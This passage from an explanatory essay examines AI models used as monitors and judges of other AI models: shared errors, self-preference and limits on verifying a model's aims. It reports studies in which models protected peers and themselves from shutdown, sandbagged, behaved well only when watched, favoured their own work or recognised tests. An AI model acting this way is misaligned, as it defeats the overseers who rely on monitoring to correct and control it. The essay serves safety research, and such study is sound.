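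The California Attorney General's technical capacity is more doubtful. According to the memorandum, he relied "expressly and solely" on information and representations from OpenAI. Senior managers must meet his office every quarter, and he can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review major transactions such as a change of control. OpenAI must give him 21 days' notice before it moves its headquarters out of the state, but the memorandum doesn't require notice before it releases a model. Delaware's attorney general had a similar emphasis. She hired lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, who are well suited to judging whether a nonprofit got a fair price but of little help in judging whether a model can escape its test environment.

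Bonta's office needs engineers and its own access to the models. Making the office more independent of the company, or electing someone of stronger character, would not provide either. But conflict-of-interest rules can keep out some of the people best able to help, as happened with Christiano. He is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. When he joined OpenAI's committee, he agreed to withdraw from the centre's work on OpenAI and from all of its model evaluations, including those of other companies' models.

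## AI models that oversee other AI models

No regulator or safety committee could hire enough engineers to read everything that 1,200 AI agents write to one another, so developers give much of the reading to other models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that language models now commonly act as monitors. They read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, so that a developer can block a harmful action in time.

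Developers also use models as judges, which score answers or pick the better of two. Judge models are faster and cheaper than human experts. Developers can use their verdicts to rank competing models or help train the next one, so a judge's mistakes can end up in the models that learn from it.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguishes three things a monitor may need to detect: mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody sanctioned. Because a monitor is also a model, its own failures fall into much the same categories.

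### A weaker overseer or a stronger one

A developer can oversee a new model with an older, weaker model or with one about as capable as the new one. The weaker model is less able to carry out a plan of its own, but it may miss faults.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately a model judges other models when it has no answer key and marks them against its own answers. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they passed wrong answers that they would also have given. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked down correct answers that differed from their own wrong ones. A weak overseer at the hospital would therefore block some sound doses that it could not have worked out itself, as well as passing faulty ones.

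A stronger overseer may see faults that a weaker one misses, but its aims are harder to vouch for. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models it tested acted to protect another model from shutdown without being told to. Some deliberately put errors in their answers, or complied only when they expected monitoring. An overseer that behaves this way gives reason to distrust its intent, even though it is skilled.

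The scenarios were artificial, and the researchers had told the models about their past dealings with the other model. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) also describes Google DeepMind research that traced earlier findings of shutdown resistance largely to prompts stressing the goal's importance. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation study, told Fortune that her prompts did not mention protecting a peer. That makes the wording a less likely cause of her results, but doesn't show how often models would protect peers in ordinary work.

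The choice of overseer depends on how likely disloyalty is and how much harm it could do. If a weak overseer passes 30 of every 100 faulty doses, and a strong one passes 5 when loyal but all 100 when disloyal, the strong one is the better choice as long as the chance of disloyalty is below about 26 percent. If a disloyal overseer could do as much harm as 1,000 ordinary faults, the limit falls to about 2.5 percent. A developer can estimate the 30 and the 5 with test cases, but has much less evidence about the chance of disloyalty. In the field of AI control, researchers plan for capable models whose intentions developers do not trust.

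### How an account of the work shifts the criterion

AI agents often describe how they did a task when they deliver the result. *Beyond Accuracy*, the study described earlier, found that these descriptions led some AI overseers to reject correct work. It measured the effect using signal detection theory.

Five models each judged 19 restaurant recommendations that had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and three whose weights anyone can download: MiniMax M2.5, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next 80B. Each recommendation had a correct version and a version that broke exactly one requirement, and the customer reviews shown always included the one that exposed the fault. The researchers varied how much the assistant wrote about its checking and whether each review was labeled with its restaurant's name. The table gives the pooled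 results for unlabeled reviews.

| Account of the work | Faults caught | Sound work rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Every requirement in turn | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| The same, plus an extra claim of verification | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, while the criterion (c) moved towards rejecting on weaker evidence. But the overseers caught nearly every faulty recommendation, so a few cases can change both statistics a great deal. They missed about 4 of 285 without an account and none with a detailed one. If they had still missed four with the detailed account, d′ would have fallen to about 1.9 and c would have reached only −1.2, and the change would have looked partly like a loss of skill. The rise in false alarms from 39 to 60 percent does not depend on those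 four cases.

Qwen3-Next's rejection rate for sound recommendations rose from 58 to 96 percent, and its reported confidence was almost the same when it was wrong as when it was right. The rejection rates of the two Claude models rose by only 8 and 11 percentage points.

Much of the problem was missing information. Without labels, the overseer's stated reason for about 60 percent of false alarms was that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Adding labels eliminated that reason and cut the odds of a false alarm by about two-thirds. But the three open-weight models still rejected sound work more often as the accounts grew longer, often because no review confirmed that a requirement was met.

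At the hospital, where one dose in ten is faulty, adding a detailed account would catch about 1.4 more faults per 1,000 doses but block another 189 sound doses. To justify that, a missed fault would have to be about 135 times as bad as a delay, but the earlier examples assumed 20. The effect could also be mistaken for a bad motive. If one vendor's system writes longer accounts than its rivals' do, a susceptible overseer will block more of that vendor's sound doses, and a breakdown by vendor will make the overseer look hostile to that vendor.

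### Mistakes that models share

Two models can agree often just because both are usually right, so a measure of shared mistakes has to allow for chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a simple correction. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, are both right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so they match on 82 percent. If they actually match on 91 percent, they have gone half of the way from chance to perfect agreement:

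(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

Their own measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability that a model assigns to each answer.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges grade answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51 percent to the Qwen model's 41. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues did not establish what causes either pattern.

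Kim and colleagues found a similar trend. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, but accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

Newer studies express this overlap as an effective number of votes. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families, and *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product data. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared open-weight judges with frontier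 judges, the most advanced models available.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: product data | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: open-weight | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: frontier and open-weight | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

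If the nine AI judges had made independent errors, their majority vote would have been about 94 percent accurate on one of Kohli's datasets. Its actual accuracy was 72 percent, no better than that of the best single judge, and when all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be defensible readings that the models share but most people don't.

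Overlap in the models' errors greatly weakens a two-person rule. If two models each miss 8 percent of faults independently, 0.64 percent get past both. With an error correlation of 0.56, about 4.8 percent get past both, so the second model catches only about two in five of the faults the first one misses.

The best models do not always fail in the most similar ways. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a common-sense test of 12 models, the weaker open-weight models' failures were the most similar to one another, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the least like the other models. A developer should therefore measure how much the overseers' failures overlap on the task they will do.

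### Favouritism without a motive

Suppose the hospital's dosing system and its AI overseer run on closely related models, and the overseer approves more of that system's faulty doses than a rival's. Its log would look like that of the reviewer who approved everything from one vendor, but the overseer may approve those doses because it would have made the same mistakes. The earlier test, which submitted one faulty dose under two vendors' names, would help to distinguish a blind spot from favoritism, because an overseer with a blind spot would approve the dose under both names.

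Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, ran a similar check on "self-preference", the tendency of judges to vote for their own answers. They took questions that a judge had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer, and found that the judge often voted for that one too. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the judges' uncertainty on such questions accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference. About half of the results stayed statistically significant, so judges do seem to have some preference for their own answers.

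Even a real preference for its own text does not require a model to have a motive. Earlier research suggests that models give higher scores to text they find more predictable, and a model's own text is predictable to it. That would explain why hiding the models' names removed only about 8 percent of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which had models rank medical answers that included their own.

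The layout of a conversation can produce favouritism as well. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions either in a new conversation or straight after producing them. In one coding test, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a dangerous change when the change appeared as its own earlier work. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. Khullar and colleagues point out that the consequences resemble collusion between copies of a model, although the cause is probably different. Moving the review to a new conversation helps with this bias, but it would not stop an overseer that was deliberately covering for its copies.

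### Random errors and consistent ones

A hospital can't show a reviewer the same dose thirty times without her noticing, but it can do this with a model. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used such repetition to split a model's error into bias, which is the consistent part, and variance, which changes from run to run:

error = bias² + variance

If the correct dose of a drug is 5 milligrams, a model that always recommends 7 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its squared error is 4. A model that recommends 3 half the time and 7 the other half is right on average, but its squared error is also 4, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

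Researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, usually at least 30 times per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest. Averaging several attempts by o4-mini reduced variance and left bias unchanged. Running an overseer several times on each dose should therefore reduce its random misses, but it won't reveal a fault that the overseer misses every time.

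Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle this, because the main experiment sorts questions by how long models reason about them. Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, but they found the same pattern when they compared longer and shorter attempts at a single question.

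*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* raises a more basic objection, that a large share of variance does not rule out a harmful goal. That seems right. Suppose an overseer passes each of one vendor's faulty doses at random with a probability of one in twenty. Its squared bias is 0.0025 and its variance is 0.0475, so variance makes up 95 percent of its error, yet every error helps that vendor. In the comments, someone who was apparently one of the researchers agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications.

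A consistent error can come from missing information, so it does not prove intent either. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) finds wrong answers that recur from run to run when a term has a special local meaning that nobody has explained to the model. If "half strength" means something unusual on one ward, an overseer may make the same mistake on every chart that uses the term until somebody adds a definition, which makes the error a failure of competence under the remedy test.

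Training that rewards the wrong thing can also cause consistent errors. Hägele and colleagues believe this was not a meaningful problem in their tasks, but worry that it would cause most of the errors in capable models whose developers specified the objective badly. A developer might train an overseer on the past decisions of the reviewer who took the supplier's bonus. The overseer could reproduce her favouritism very reliably, and a more skilled overseer would reproduce it more closely. To find out whether the overseer also pursues a goal of its own, the hospital would have to check whether its errors change when nobody will recheck its work.

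### Which human safeguards carry over

Testing on known cases works even better for models than for people, because a developer can run thousands of cases without tiring or offending anyone. UK AISI used a model to look for cheating by other models in its evaluations, and estimated how much the model missed by testing it on examples that staff had found by hand. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share.

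Such tests can still make an overseer look better than it is. The bias Khullar and colleagues measured mostly disappeared when models rated work by people or by other models, so the test cases should include work the overseer has just produced. Testing for intent is harder because a model may recognise the test. According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, frontier models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

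Choosing overseers from different model families helps only somewhat with honest mistakes. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were almost equally correlated between frontier judges from different companies and those from the same one. A frontier judge and an open-weight judge shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. But the panel that mixed them was slightly less accurate on one dataset than a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok, because the weaker models were wrong so often.

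Training the same model twice adds very little. When Hossain and colleagues trained two Qwen judges that differed only in their random starting point, the second added about 0.1 of an effective vote. Overseers trained by separate companies are also less likely to share a hidden aim, because a badly designed reward or a corrupt employee at one company is less likely to affect both. A hospital that distrusts its overseers' intentions therefore has a reason to buy from two companies even if their models make the same honest mistakes.

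Human spot checks remain necessary because models can share a bias that people lack. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not. Adding more AI judges does not remove a bias they all have. Statistical correction can reduce the human work, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that it cannot cut the number of trusted answers needed by more than half when a judge is no more capable than the model it marks.

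Pay, shame and dismissal do not work on AI models the way they work on people. Reward during training is the nearest thing to pay, but it changes the model itself, sometimes in ways nobody intended, whereas a bonus gives a person a reason to act differently. A model can write an apology, but this is little evidence that anything like shame would restrain it later. A hospital can replace a model overnight, but a replacement from the same family may have the same fault. The threat of replacement may also backfire, since the models in the peer-preservation study resisted their own shutdown as well.

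### Verifying a model's aims

Researchers disagree about how far anyone can verify a model's aims. The more hopeful ones think developers can already inspect a model in ways no employer could inspect a person. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that overseers can search a model's written reasoning for the intent to misbehave, although they will miss some misbehaviour. Developers can also examine a model's internal activity, or rerun the model with altered evidence, as Anthropic did after its models broke into outside systems. In May 2026, after interviewing 25 experts, UK AISI judged that existing techniques largely work well for today's systems.

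But the same report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, including new designs that would let models reason without writing anything down. The experts also disagreed about how much developers can learn from "honeypots", scenarios built to bring out bad behaviour before release. A model that recognises such a test may behave well only in that test. By December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, and Taylor and colleagues wrote that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

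Current methods can find a bad aim that shows up in a model's reasoning or behaviour, but they can't establish that a model with a clean record has no bad aims. They therefore give developers better grounds for rejecting an AI overseer than for trusting one with decisions where a single betrayal would be catastrophic.
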